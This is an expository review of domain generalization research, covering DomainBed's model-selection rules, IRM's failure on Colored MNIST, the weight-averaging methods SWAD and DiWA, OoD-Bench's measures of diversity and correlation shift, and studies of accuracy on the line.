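DomainBed includes four datasets besides Colored MNIST, PACS and OfficeHome. Rotated MNIST has digits turned to six angles, VLCS combines four photo collections, TerraIncognita has camera-trap pictures from four locations, and DomainNet has 586,575 pictures of 345 kinds of object in six styles.

Besides ERM and IRM, the nine methods include four that match the distribution of features across domains: CORAL, DANN, a version of DANN that does this within each class, and MMD. Group DRO gives more weight to the training domains with the highest loss. Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains, and MLDG repeatedly holds out some of the training domains and trains the model to generalise to them.

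For each method and held-out domain, the researchers drew 20 random combinations of hyperparameters and trained a network with each. They then repeated the whole study twice with new hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits, so that their error margins would account for chance in the search. In total they trained 45,900 networks. With nine methods and 31 domains across the seven datasets, holding out each domain once takes 31 × 9 × 20 × 3 = 16,740 networks. Most of the others were presumably for cross-validation, which requires networks trained with two domains held out.

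### Three ways to choose a network

After training 20 networks, an experimenter still has to pick one. DomainBed compares three rules for doing this.

In training-domain validation, researchers set aside 20% of each training domain, pool these pictures, and pick the network with the highest accuracy on them. The method assumes that test pictures resemble training pictures, even though the field studies what happens when they don't.

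Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation imitates the out-of-domain test using only the training domains. With three training domains, the experimenter trains three networks for each combination of hyperparameters. Each network is trained on two of the domains and tested on the third. The experimenter then picks the combination with the highest average accuracy and uses it to train a new network on all three domains. This method assumes that the training and test domains all come from the same wider population of domains.

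Oracle selection picks the network with the highest accuracy on a labelled part of the held-out domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to compare methods, because a real user wouldn't have those labels. To reduce the advantage, they evaluated only the final version of each network, which allows each method 20 evaluations on the held-out domain. Because of this limit, oracle selection can occasionally score lower than training-domain validation, as it does for ERM on OfficeHome.

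The table shows average accuracy over the held-out domains. The last column averages all seven datasets.

| Selection rule | Method | Colored MNIST | PACS | OfficeHome | Seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | ERM | 52.0% | 85.7% | 67.5% | 67.0% |
| | IRM | 51.8% | 84.4% | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| | CORAL | 51.7% | 86.0% | 68.6% | 67.2% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | ERM | 34.2% | 83.3% | 67.3% | 63.8% |
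| | IRM | 36.3% | 82.9% | 66.7% | 62.9% |
| | CORAL | 29.9% | 83.6% | 68.6% | 63.9% |
| Oracle | ERM | 58.5% | 87.1% | 67.1% | 68.9% |
| | IRM | 70.2% | 84.6% | 67.2% | 69.2% |
| | CORAL | 57.6% | 86.9% | 68.6% | 69.1% |

None of the other eight methods beat ERM's seven-dataset average by more than a point under any selection rule. ERM also beat the best earlier published averages, by 1.2 points on PACS and 2.0 on OfficeHome. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say this doesn't refute the earlier papers, since the older methods might also improve with a larger network and better data augmentation.

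The largest lead over ERM was 0.9 points, for MMD under cross-validation. It means little because it depends on Colored MNIST, where both methods did worse than guessing, with MMD at 42.6% and ERM at 34.2%. Without that dataset, MMD would be slightly behind ERM. IRM had a small lead under oracle selection, but it would be almost two points behind without Colored MNIST.

### How much the rule decides on Colored MNIST

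IRM ranks eighth of the nine methods by average score under training-domain validation and second under oracle selection. The scores for each held-out domain of Colored MNIST explain the difference.

| Selection rule | Method | 10% disagreement | 20% disagreement | 90% disagreement (reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | ERM | 72.7% | 73.2% | 10.0% |
| | IRM | 72.0% | 73.2% | 10.1% |
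| Leave-one-domain-out | ERM | 46.0% | 46.6% | 10.0% |
| | IRM | 49.3% | 49.5% | 10.0% |
| Oracle | ERM | 72.3% | 73.1% | 30.0% |
| | IRM | 72.7% | 72.8% | 65.2% |

IRM scores 10.1% or 65.2% on the held-out reversed domain, depending only on the selection rule. Training-domain validation fails here because the validation pictures have the same shortcut as the training pictures. A network that follows colour is right on 85% of the validation pictures, while one that follows shape can't beat 75%. With about 9,300 validation pictures, chance almost never closes that ten-point gap. If any of the 20 IRM networks has a penalty too weak to suppress colour, training-domain validation selects such a network.

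DomainBed's search draws IRM's penalty weight evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.1 and 100,000, so only about three trials in 20 exceed 10,000, the smallest weight that Ahuja and colleagues tried. Choosing among the trials by training-domain validation in effect turns IRM back into ERM.

Cross-validation has the same problem when the reversed domain is held out. Both training domains link colour to the label in the same direction, so a network that learns to predict the label from colour in one does well on the other.

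It fails differently when either of the other two domains is held out. If the 10% domain is held out, cross-validation trains each network on either the 20% domain or the reversed one and tests it on the other. Colour is the better predictor within each domain, so a network that learns well will follow colour. It will then be right on 10% of the reversed pictures if it learned from the 20% domain, and on 20% of the pictures in the 20% domain if it learned from the reversed one, an average of 15%. A network that has learned nothing scores about 50%, so cross-validation selects hyperparameters that prevent learning, perhaps because the learning rate is too low or the penalty too heavy. A new network trained on both domains with these hyperparameters also learns almost nothing, which explains the scores between 46% and 50%.

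IRM can't avoid this, because it has no second domain to compare with the one the network is trained on. On PACS and OfficeHome, each cross-validation network is trained on two domains, and the rule is much less harmful. It lowers ERM's accuracy by 2.4 points on PACS and 0.2 on OfficeHome.

Oracle selection shows that some of the IRM networks had mostly stopped using colour. An IRM network that scores 65.2% in the reversed domain follows shape in about 85% of the conflicts between shape and colour, while an ERM network that scores 30.0% does so in about 31%. But finding the IRM network required several thousand labelled pictures from the reversed domain, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that someone with that many labels could train on them instead. They conclude that a method is incomplete without a way to choose its hyperparameters, and by that standard IRM is only a partial solution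 to Colored MNIST.

### Later attempts to choose better

Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested whether a better version of cross-validation could beat ordinary validation on photographs and drawings. Zaveri trained networks with 64 combinations of hyperparameters and used the results on VLCS and OfficeHome to design a rule:

1. Keep the 16 combinations with the best training-domain validation.
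2. Leave out each training domain in turn and measure accuracy on it.
3. Choose the combination with the highest average accuracy minus its standard deviation across domains, which favours settings that work evenly.

Zaveri then finalized the rule before testing it on two new datasets, TerraIncognita and SVIRO (pictures of car interiors, divided into ten domains). This matters because a rule designed and tested on the same held-out domains has indirectly used their labels.

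The new rule gained 0.4 points on TerraIncognita and lost 0.3 on SVIRO. Its average gain was 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +1.0, and it did worse than ordinary validation on nine of the 14 held-out domains. Zaveri also found no clear gain in an earlier experiment on PACS that rewarded a high score in the worst training domain. The networks had most of their layers frozen and trained for only 200 steps, so hyperparameters might matter more in longer training.

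Choosing hyperparameters by validation accuracy often misses better networks. In an experiment on coloured digits, *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) chose hyperparameters by accuracy on a held-out training domain, and many of the rejected networks did better on the test domain than the selected ones.

Choosing when to stop training is also difficult. Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble of Averages*, tracked networks during training and found that accuracy on the held-out domain fluctuated while validation accuracy stayed fairly steady. On TerraIncognita, the rank correlation between the two within a run was only 0.03 to 0.30, where 1 would mean that both ranked the versions of a network in the same order. Picking the version with the best validation accuracy was therefore close to picking at random.

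### Doubts about the benchmark

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also question the datasets. They ask why anyone should expect a network trained on realistic photographs to recognise cartoons, and whether any features identify a digit at every angle. They also ask whether ERM's scores are as good as possible or all the methods are equally bad, since nobody had established upper limits. They suggest medical images from different hospitals, or driving in different cities, as more useful tests.

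The rankings may also partly reflect chance. On PACS with training-domain validation, CORAL leads ERM by 0.3 points, with standard errors of 0.2 and 0.5. That difference could easily be luck, since one of the nine methods would come first even if all were equally good. CORAL's lead on OfficeHome is more convincing because it is 1.1 to 1.5 points under all three rules, although the rules partly choose from the same networks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* adds that datasets with four or six domains are too small to compare methods on their worst cases, and that averages alone can mislead.

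Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, point out that information from the test domain can leak into the choice of hyperparameters even when researchers follow the rules. DomainBed requires training 60 networks for each method and held-out domain, so researchers often narrow the search to save computing time. If they know which settings work on the test domain, that knowledge can influence the range they choose. DomainBed also lets a method use different hyperparameters for each held-out domain, while a real user would have to choose a single combination to use on all new domains.

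Yu and colleagues propose testing each network on several held-out domains at once. In four experiments on larger datasets, going from one test domain to three reduced the advantage of oracle selection by 35% to 79%, because settings that suit one domain by chance are unlikely to suit all three. This would be hard with PACS or OfficeHome, since holding out three of their four domains would leave only one for training. Yu and colleagues also object to the pretrained networks that DomainBed uses, because these affect how methods rank.

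Papers still use different selection rules, which makes their scores hard to compare. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) uses training-domain validation, while *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports its main results under oracle selection. *PEER pressure* (2025) also tunes on the test domain, following earlier work. *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) uses oracle selection for Colored MNIST and training-domain validation for OfficeHome. Using oracle selection for Colored MNIST is understandable, because training-domain validation would make almost any method fail on the reversed domain, but it means that only the OfficeHome scores measure performance without tuning on the test domain.

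### Weight averaging

The clearest improvements on PACS and OfficeHome came from averaging a network's weights, not from penalties that compare domains. During training, the weights keep changing even after accuracy levels off. Weight averaging takes the mean of the weights from many training steps and uses it for the final network. The result is a single network, so classifying an image takes no longer than it would without averaging.

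*SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) averages the model's weights from every training step within a window. The window opens when the validation loss stops falling and closes when it has clearly risen, a sign of overfitting. In the paper's experiments, this raised accuracy from 84.2% to 88.1% on PACS and from 67.6% to 70.6% on OfficeHome. Combining SWAD with CORAL gave 88.3% and 71.3%, so CORAL added little to averaging alone.

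Arpit and colleagues found that a simpler version of SWAD works about as well. They average the weights from near the beginning of training until the end, which avoids SWAD's three extra settings. Averaging also made validation accuracy a more reliable guide to test accuracy. On TerraIncognita, the rank correlation between the two within a run rose from at most 0.30 to between 0.52 and 0.90.

An ensemble instead averages the predictions of several networks. Arpit and colleagues combined six weight-averaged networks this way and beat ordinary ERM by about four points across five datasets. But an ensemble has to run every network on every picture.

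Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, start 20 training runs from the same pretrained network, give each run its own hyperparameters, and average the weights of the 20 resulting networks. A hyperparameter search produces these networks anyway, so their method, DiWA, uses the 19 that an experimenter would normally throw away. It works only if the runs stay fairly similar. If the hyperparameters are very different, or the final layer starts from different weights in each run, the averaged network can perform worse than the networks that went into it.

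The table shows their own runs, all with training-domain validation.

| Method | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, best of 20 runs | 85.5% | 67.4% |
| Weights averaged within one run | 87.9% | 70.3% |
| Ensemble of 20 runs | 88.0% | 70.5% |
| DiWA, 20 runs | 88.8% | 71.0% |
| DiWA, 60 runs | 89.0% | 71.6% |

Most of the gain comes from averaging within a single run, and using 20 or 60 runs adds about a point. Fitting the final layer before training the rest of the network also raised accuracy on OfficeHome, to 69.4% for ERM and 72.8% for DiWA with 60 runs.

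These runs used a narrower range of hyperparameters than DomainBed's, and Ramé and colleagues say this improved their ERM scores too. A method tested with the narrow range therefore has an advantage over a baseline copied from DomainBed. A better baseline can also shrink apparent gains, and *ERM++* (2023) provides one by adding further training techniques to ERM.

### Why averaging helps with sketches but not with colour

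Cha and colleagues attribute the gains to flatness. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights barely change the loss. They prove an upper bound on error in a new domain that is lower for flatter solutions, but the bound also contains a term for the distance between domains, which flatness doesn't reduce. Their own results also fit this explanation poorly, because SAM, which seeks flat solutions directly, scored 85.5% on PACS against 85.3% for ERM in the same experiment.

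Ramé and colleagues offer an explanation that fits the results better. For squared error, the expected error of an average of M networks is approximately

bias² + variance ÷ M + covariance × (M − 1) ÷ M

Bias is the error that remains in the average prediction of all possible runs. Variance measures how much individual runs differ from that average, and covariance measures how much two runs differ from it in the same direction. Suppose the squared bias is 0.10, the variance 0.08 and the covariance 0.03. A single network then has an error of 0.18, and an average of 20 networks has an error of 0.13. With a squared bias of 0.60, averaging would reduce the error only from 0.68 to 0.63.

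Under some simplifying assumptions, one can prove that a correlation shift increases bias, while a diversity shift increases variance. When the sketches in PACS are held out for testing, they look unlike anything in the training data, so different runs make different guesses about them, and averaging the runs cancels some of the mistakes. On Colored MNIST, every run learns that colour predicts the label, so they all make the same mistake and averaging does not remove it.

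Their results on Colored MNIST are consistent with this. In the reversed domain, ERM scored 10.3%, an ensemble of 20 runs scored 9.9% and DiWA scored 10.6%. Oracle selection raised ERM to 21.5% but left DiWA at 10.6%, because DiWA averages all the runs instead of choosing among them.

On PACS and OfficeHome, averaging seems mainly to improve networks in general. Cha and colleagues found that on PACS, SWAD raised in-distribution accuracy from 96.6% to 97.7% and out-of-distribution accuracy from 85.3% to 87.1%. It removed about a third of the errors on familiar domains and an eighth of those on new ones, and the gap between the two accuracies shrank by only 0.7 points.

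General improvement doesn't fully explain these gains, though. CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another, raised in-distribution accuracy almost as much as SWAD did but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy to 83.8%. DiWA's gains on PACS were also uneven, at 6.7 points on sketches, 3.2 on cartoons, 2.5 on art and 0.5 on photographs. Photographs had little room for improvement, but DiWA removed a larger share of the errors on sketches (29%) than on any other domain. On OfficeHome, its gains were similar across domains, between 2.9 and 4.4 points.

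The gain on sketches could mean that averaged networks rely less on texture, or only that their predictions on unfamiliar pictures are less erratic. An ImageNet experiment by Cha and colleagues gives more direct evidence about shortcuts. On a test that puts objects in front of misleading backgrounds, SWAD raised accuracy, but only from 8.7% to 11.8%.

### Comparisons from 2026

Recent results still don't produce a stable ranking. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives these scores for PACS:

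| Method | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.2% | 76.0% | 95.9% | 77.1% | 83.8% |
| IRM | 83.0% | 74.5% | 95.8% | 71.1% | 81.1% |
| CORAL | 85.2% | 76.6% | 95.1% | 77.1% | 83.5% |
| Fishr | 87.4% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| SAGM | 87.5% | 80.7% | 96.4% | 81.0% | 86.4% |
| DynMoE | 89.0% | 81.2% | 98.9% | 71.7% | 85.2% |

SAGM, which optimizes for flat solutions, has the highest average here. DynMoE, which sends different inputs through different parts of the network, averages 1.4 points higher than ERM but scores 5.4 points lower on sketches, the domain least like a photograph. ERM's average is 1.9 points lower here than in DomainBed, a larger gap than most gains that papers report. But the paper's ERM scores on TerraIncognita match DomainBed's exactly, so the researchers probably copied some baselines and ran others themselves.

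A method's lead can also depend on how much of the network it trains. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports gains of 2.1 points on PACS and 3.1 on OfficeHome with all the layers before the classifier frozen. When the researchers trained the whole network and held out the PACS photographs, their method scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. This is a weak test because photographs are the easiest PACS domain, but it provides no evidence that the advantage remains when the whole network is trained.

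Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, repeated the DomainBed comparison for systems that combine inputs such as video, sound and text. They trained 7,402 networks and chose among them by training-domain validation. They conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal gains over ERM. This fits their sentiment analysis results, where the best method led by one point, but it fits their motor fault results less well, where the best method scored 78.2% and ERM 69.9%. No method was consistently ahead. One that led on two of the four versions of a kitchen video task came last on motor faults, behind ERM.

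## What kind of shift each benchmark contains

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that empirical risk minimization (ERM) was hard to beat on average over seven datasets. That average combines the reversed colour-label correlation in Colored MNIST with the new styles in PACS and OfficeHome, so a method could perform well on one kind of shift and badly on the other.

Researchers measure what a dataset tests in two main ways. They compare the images in the training and test domains, or they compare the accuracy of many different networks on each domain.

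### Formulas for the two shifts

*OoD-Bench* defines diversity shift and correlation shift in terms of features that don't determine the label, such as colour or background. Let z be one value of such a feature, p(z) its probability in the training data and q(z) its probability in the test data. Let S be the set of values that occur in only one of the two, and T the set of values that occur in both. Then

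diversity shift = ½ × the sum over z in S of |p(z) − q(z)|

correlation shift = ½ × the sum over z in T of √(p(z) × q(z)) × D(z)

where D(z) is the sum over all labels y of |p(y given z) − q(y given z)|. It measures how much the label probabilities change for pictures with the value z. The square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either domain. For features that vary continuously, the sums become integrals. Both shifts lie between 0 and 1, and the definitions assume that each class is equally common in training and test.

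Take Colored MNIST with colour as the only feature. Half the digits are red in both training and test, and colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test. Among red digits, the probability of "high" therefore falls from 0.85 to 0.10, and the probability of "low" rises from 0.15 to 0.90. These changes add up to 1.5, and green digits give the same total, so

correlation shift = ½ × (0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1.5) = 0.75

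The diversity shift is 0, because both colours occur in both domains.

Now suppose that 40% of the test digits are blue, a colour absent from training, and the rest are still half red and half green. The diversity shift becomes ½ × 0.4 = 0.2. The correlation shift falls to 0.58 because it includes only the feature values that both domains share. For the same reason, the two shifts cannot add up to more than 1.

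### Estimating the shifts from pictures

Nobody has a list of the relevant features for photographs, so *OoD-Bench* uses a network to find them:

1. Train a network to tell which domain a picture came from, given the picture and its label. Each domain and class supplies equally many pictures.
2. Use the trained network to turn each picture into eight features.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the distribution of these features in each domain, a technique called kernel density estimation.
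4. Sample 10,000 points from the space of features. Points where one domain's curve is almost zero count towards diversity shift, and points where both curves are clearly above zero count towards correlation shift.

The network in the first step needs the label as well as the picture, because colour alone doesn't reveal the domain in Colored MNIST, where red digits are equally common in training and test. But if the colour and label agree, the picture came from the training data with a probability of 0.85 ÷ (0.85 + 0.10), or 89%.

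The procedure was checked on versions of Colored MNIST with a single training domain, in which colour disagreed with the label 10% of the time. The middle column below gives the formula's result when colour is the only feature.

| Disagreement in the test domain | Correlation shift by the formula | Estimated correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.34 |
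| 30% | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.00 |

The estimates were 10% to 20% too low but followed the right pattern, and the estimated diversity shift was zero throughout. When the test digits were blue instead, the estimates were 0.93 for diversity shift and 0.00 for correlation shift, close to the correct values of 1 and 0. Earth mover's distance, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, changed only from 0.08 to 0.06 over the five rows of the table, so it would barely have reflected the correlation shift.

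The exact figures depend on the network used to separate the domains. On Colored MNIST, one type of network gave estimates between 0.16 and 0.77 after 500 rounds of training and between 0.82 and 0.98 after 4,000. One estimate of diversity shift on PACS was 2.68, although the maximum possible value is 1. The broad contrast between the benchmarks is more reliable, since every estimate of correlation shift on PACS was 0.02 or lower.

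### Estimates for each dataset

The table gives average estimates over five runs.

| Dataset | What changes at test time | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Style | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| OfficeHome | Style | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | Style | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| TerraIncognita | Camera location | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| Colored MNIST | Link between colour and label | 0.00 | 0.55 |
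| Celebrity photographs | Link between gender and hair colour | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| NICO | Link between surroundings and class | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet-V2 | A newly collected set of photographs | 0.01 | 0.49 |

PACS and OfficeHome mainly contain diversity shift, while Colored MNIST mainly contains correlation shift, as their construction suggests. OfficeHome's diversity shift of 0.17 is surprisingly low for a dataset that includes clip art and photographs, though two of its domains, product pictures and real-world photographs, look fairly similar apart from the background.

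An estimated correlation shift of zero is weak evidence that a dataset has no changing shortcut, because the estimation procedure seems to miss much of the correlation shift in real photographs. *OoD-Bench* arranged NICO, whose groups are known, so that in training most animals were in a forest or on grass and most vehicles were on snow or a beach, and in the test the pattern was reversed. With surroundings as the only feature, the formula gives a correlation shift of 0.86, but the estimate was 0.24. In the celebrity photographs, about 6% of the men and 94% of the women in training were blond, compared with half of each in the test. The formula gives 0.44 for gender alone, but the estimate was 0.29.

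The estimate of correlation shift could miss even more in PACS. A network can tell sketches from photographs by style alone, so it may not learn subtler differences, such as whether horses appear on grass more often in one domain than in another. A diversity shift of 0.81 also limits the correlation shift to 0.19.

The ImageNet results are harder to explain. ImageNet-R differs from ordinary photographs much as the drawn domains of PACS do, yet its estimated shift is mostly correlation shift. ImageNet-V2 is meant to resemble the original ImageNet, and people can hardly see a difference, but its correlation shift is almost as large as that of Colored MNIST. Some of that figure may be estimation error, because ImageNet-V2 has only ten pictures per class.

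### How methods rank on each kind of shift

*OoD-Bench* compared ERM with 15 other methods on seven of these datasets. The diversity datasets were PACS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and Camelyon17, and the correlation datasets were Colored MNIST, the celebrity photographs and NICO. Each method got +1 for every dataset where its accuracy was above ERM's error margin, −1 where it was below, and 0 otherwise. The table shows nine of the methods. During training, RSC hides the features that a network relies on most, and SagNet teaches a network to ignore style.

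| Method | PACS | OfficeHome | Colored MNIST | Score on diversity datasets | Score on correlation datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | 82.8% | 62.9% | 28.6% | +2 | −1 |
| MMD | 81.7% | 63.8% | 50.7% | +2 | −1 |
| SagNet | 81.6% | 62.7% | 30.5% | +1 | −2 |
| ERM | 81.5% | 63.3% | 29.9% | 0 | 0 |
| CORAL | 81.6% | 63.8% | 30.0% | 0 | −1 |
| IRM | 81.1% | 63.0% | 60.2% | −1 | 0 |
| V-REx | 81.8% | 63.5% | 56.3% | −1 | +1 |
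| Group DRO | 80.4% | 63.2% | 32.5% | −1 | +1 |
| DANN | 81.1% | 62.9% | 24.5% | −2 | −3 |

Three methods beat ERM on the diversity datasets and two beat it on the correlation datasets, but all five did worse than ERM on the other group.

The scores make the pattern look more convincing than it is. ERM's error margin on PACS rounds to 0.0, so SagNet and CORAL each earned a point there for leading by 0.1 percentage points, well within their own error margins. V-REx and group DRO have positive scores only because of Colored MNIST, since neither differed clearly from ERM on the celebrity photographs or NICO. IRM's lead of 30 percentage points on Colored MNIST didn't carry over to those two datasets either.

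The researchers also chose hyperparameters differently for the two groups. They used oracle selection for Colored MNIST and the celebrity photographs, but training-domain validation for PACS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita. This may explain some of the contrast between the groups.

In an extra test on ImageNet-V2, ERM scored 32.4%, CORAL 31.9%, SagNet 31.0% and RSC 28.3%. The last three rank in the opposite order on the diversity datasets, which fits the idea that ImageNet-V2 mainly involves correlation shift. But the order of three methods would be reversed by chance one time in six.

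### Accuracy on the line

The other way to measure what a dataset tests is to train many networks on the same data and plot each one's accuracy on new data from the training domains (horizontal axis) against its accuracy on the test domain (vertical axis). If the points lie close to a rising straight line, networks that do better in distribution also do better out of distribution. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found this pattern for a wide range of models on variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, satellite images, wildlife photographs and a synthetic task of judging an object's pose.

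The line is straight only if both axes use a probit scale. The probit of an accuracy is the value on the horizontal axis of a standard bell curve that has that share of the area under the curve to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes about 3. The scale stretches the region near 100%, where one percentage point is a large share of the remaining errors.

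Suppose a shift lowers every network's probit by 1. A network with 84.1% accuracy in distribution then scores 50% out of distribution, one with 97.7% scores 84.1%, and one with 99.9% scores 97.7%. The drops are 34, 14 and 2 percentage points, so the networks lie on a curve when plotted by accuracy, but on a straight line when plotted by probit.

Many researchers took the pattern to mean that spurious correlations are uncommon in practice. If networks often gained training accuracy from shortcuts that fail on the test domain, the most accurate networks should sometimes do worst there. This interpretation also implies that raising ordinary accuracy is enough to make a classifier more robust.

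### When a shift can expose a shortcut

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, that the line appears because the usual benchmarks don't include shifts that make shortcuts harmful. They call such benchmarks misspecified, meaning that a network can use every correlation in the training data and still do well on the test. A high score on one of them is then no evidence that a method has removed a shortcut.

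In an earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) show that a test is useful only if the correlations between the label and non-causal features either reverse in the test domain or become weak enough relative to the noise. They also show that when these correlations reverse, there is no strong positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

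In the training domains of Colored MNIST, a network that always follows colour is right 85% of the time, and one that always follows shape 75% of the time. The colour network's accuracy in a test domain depends on how often colour agrees with the label there.

| Colour agreement in the test domain | Network that follows colour | Network that follows shape | Direction of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
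| 90% | 90% | 75% | Rising |
| 80% | 80% | 75% | Rising |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | Falling |
| 10% | 10% | 75% | Falling |

Networks that follow colour in some conflicts and shape in others fall between these extremes. In the last row, a network loses 6.5 percentage points in the test domain for every point it gains in training by following colour. In this example the line falls whenever colour agrees with the label less than 75% of the time, so the shortcut has to become less reliable than the stable feature but doesn't have to reverse.

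Of the three standard rounds on Colored MNIST, only the one that holds out the reversed domain meets the condition.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues then examined datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection built around real uses such as tumour detection and wildlife monitoring. Most of the leading benchmarks showed accuracy on the line, so by this argument they can't test whether a method resists shortcuts. According to Stanford HAI, the paper advises researchers to prefer benchmarks that don't show this pattern, avoid averaging results across datasets, and reconsider how they select models. Model selection matters because, where out-of-distribution accuracy falls as training-domain accuracy rises, training-domain validation tends to pick the network that does worst out of distribution.

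### Inverse lines inside ordinary benchmarks

The line can rise for a whole test set without rising for every part of it. Suppose colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in most test pictures and 10% of the time in the rest. Overall agreement stays above 75%, and the line keeps rising, until the second group makes up nearly a fifth of the pictures.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched real benchmarks for such hidden groups. Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

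1. Train hundreds or thousands of networks with different designs, pretraining and hyperparameters on the same training domains.
2. Record which test pictures each network classifies correctly.
3. Fix a number of test pictures to select, and give every picture a weight between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent until the networks' accuracy on the selected pictures has the lowest possible correlation with their in-distribution accuracy.
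5. Measure the correlation again on networks that played no part in the selection.

They use "accuracy on the line" for a correlation above 0.3 and "accuracy on the inverse line" for one below −0.3, where networks with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse out of distribution. The table shows the correlation over all test images and the largest group they found with an inverse line.

| Dataset | Held-out domain | Correlation, all pictures | Largest inverse group | Share of test data |
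|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Sketch | 0.81 | 250 | 6% |
| VLCS | LabelMe photographs | Above 0.3 | 800 | 30% |
| TerraIncognita | Camera location 46 | 0.89 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital 4 | Above 0.3 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital 5 | Above 0.3 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Chest X-rays | A hospital collection (MIMIC) | 0.86 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments | Demographic groups | Above 0.3 | 25,000 | 47% |

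The study doesn't include OfficeHome. It holds out only the sketches in PACS, so these figures may not apply to the other three styles.

The inverse group is small for sketches. The correlation was 0.01 on the selected 60% of sketches and 0.81 on all of them. Networks that classify photographs, paintings and cartoons better therefore usually classify sketches better too. This agrees with the estimate in *OoD-Bench* that PACS contains hardly any correlation shift.

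The two measures give different results for TerraIncognita and Camelyon17. Both datasets had an estimated correlation shift of zero, but at least a quarter of each one's test pictures can form an inverse group. In TerraIncognita, this group included half-hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the pictures left out looked like the training data, such as a bobcat in the centre of the frame in daylight. Networks may have learned cues that work in daylight but fail at night. This is further evidence that the estimates in *OoD-Bench* miss some correlation shifts.

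The chest X-ray result is the most striking, because 77% of the test set can have an inverse line while the whole set has a strong rising one. The task was to decide whether an X-ray showed any abnormality. The selected X-rays differed from the rest in the patients' sex and race, and in how often they showed medical devices and certain conditions of the lining of the lungs. The medical-device category includes chest drains, which were the shortcut in the collapsed-lung studies, but the result doesn't show that the networks relied on drains here.

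A search for a negative correlation could find one by chance, so the researchers ran several checks. Random groups of pictures still showed a positive correlation. The pictures that networks misclassified most often had a correlation near zero, so the groups with a negative correlation aren't simply the hardest pictures. The negative correlation also remained, though weaker, when the researchers selected pictures with one type of network and tested them with an entirely different type, such as CNNs and transformers.

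These checks don't fully rule out wrong labels as a cause. If a picture of a dog is labeled "horse", a good network will classify it as a dog and be marked wrong, while a poor one will sometimes classify it as a horse and be marked right. Wrong labels can't explain much of the chest X-ray result unless most of the labels are unreliable. They could explain more of the 6% in PACS, although few of that dataset's labels seem to be wrong.

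The later study suggests that several benchmarks with accuracy on the line do contain spurious correlations that models should ignore, but that the harm these cause doesn't show in the overall accuracy. This weakens part of the original argument, because Salaudeen said, according to Stanford HAI, that such benchmarks don't contain these correlations.

### What else can change the line

Whether accuracy in the reversed domain rises or falls with accuracy in the training domains depends on which networks a researcher plots. Suppose that every network follows shape in 80% of the Colored MNIST pictures where shape and colour conflict, and the networks differ only in how much they have learned. A fully trained network scores 77% in the training domains and 62% in the reversed domain. One that guesses on half the pictures scores 63.5% and 56%. These networks form a rising line, even though the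 test domain reverses the shortcut. The line falls only if the plot includes networks that differ in how much they use colour.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Teney and colleagues that found this dependence in real data. With a more varied selection of models, some datasets showed patterns other than a strong rising line, including falling ones. Accuracy on the line therefore results partly from how networks are usually trained. Partly for this reason, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues kept adding networks until one more changed the correlation by less than 1%. That took 1,010 networks for VLCS and 610 for Camelyon17, whereas some earlier studies had used only tens.

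Label noise can also reverse the slope of the line. In the covariate-shift version of Colored MNIST, which has no flipped labels, shape always predicts the label correctly. A network that follows shape in a fraction q of the images where shape and colour conflict scores 85 + 15q per cent in training and 10 + 90q per cent in the reversed domain, so the line rises. If the experimenter flips more than 15 per cent of the labels and bases the colours on the flipped labels, shape becomes less accurate than colour in training and the line falls. Colour is equally reliable in both cases. More generally, a 2024 paper by Sanyal and colleagues found that noisy labels, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to make in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negatively correlated.

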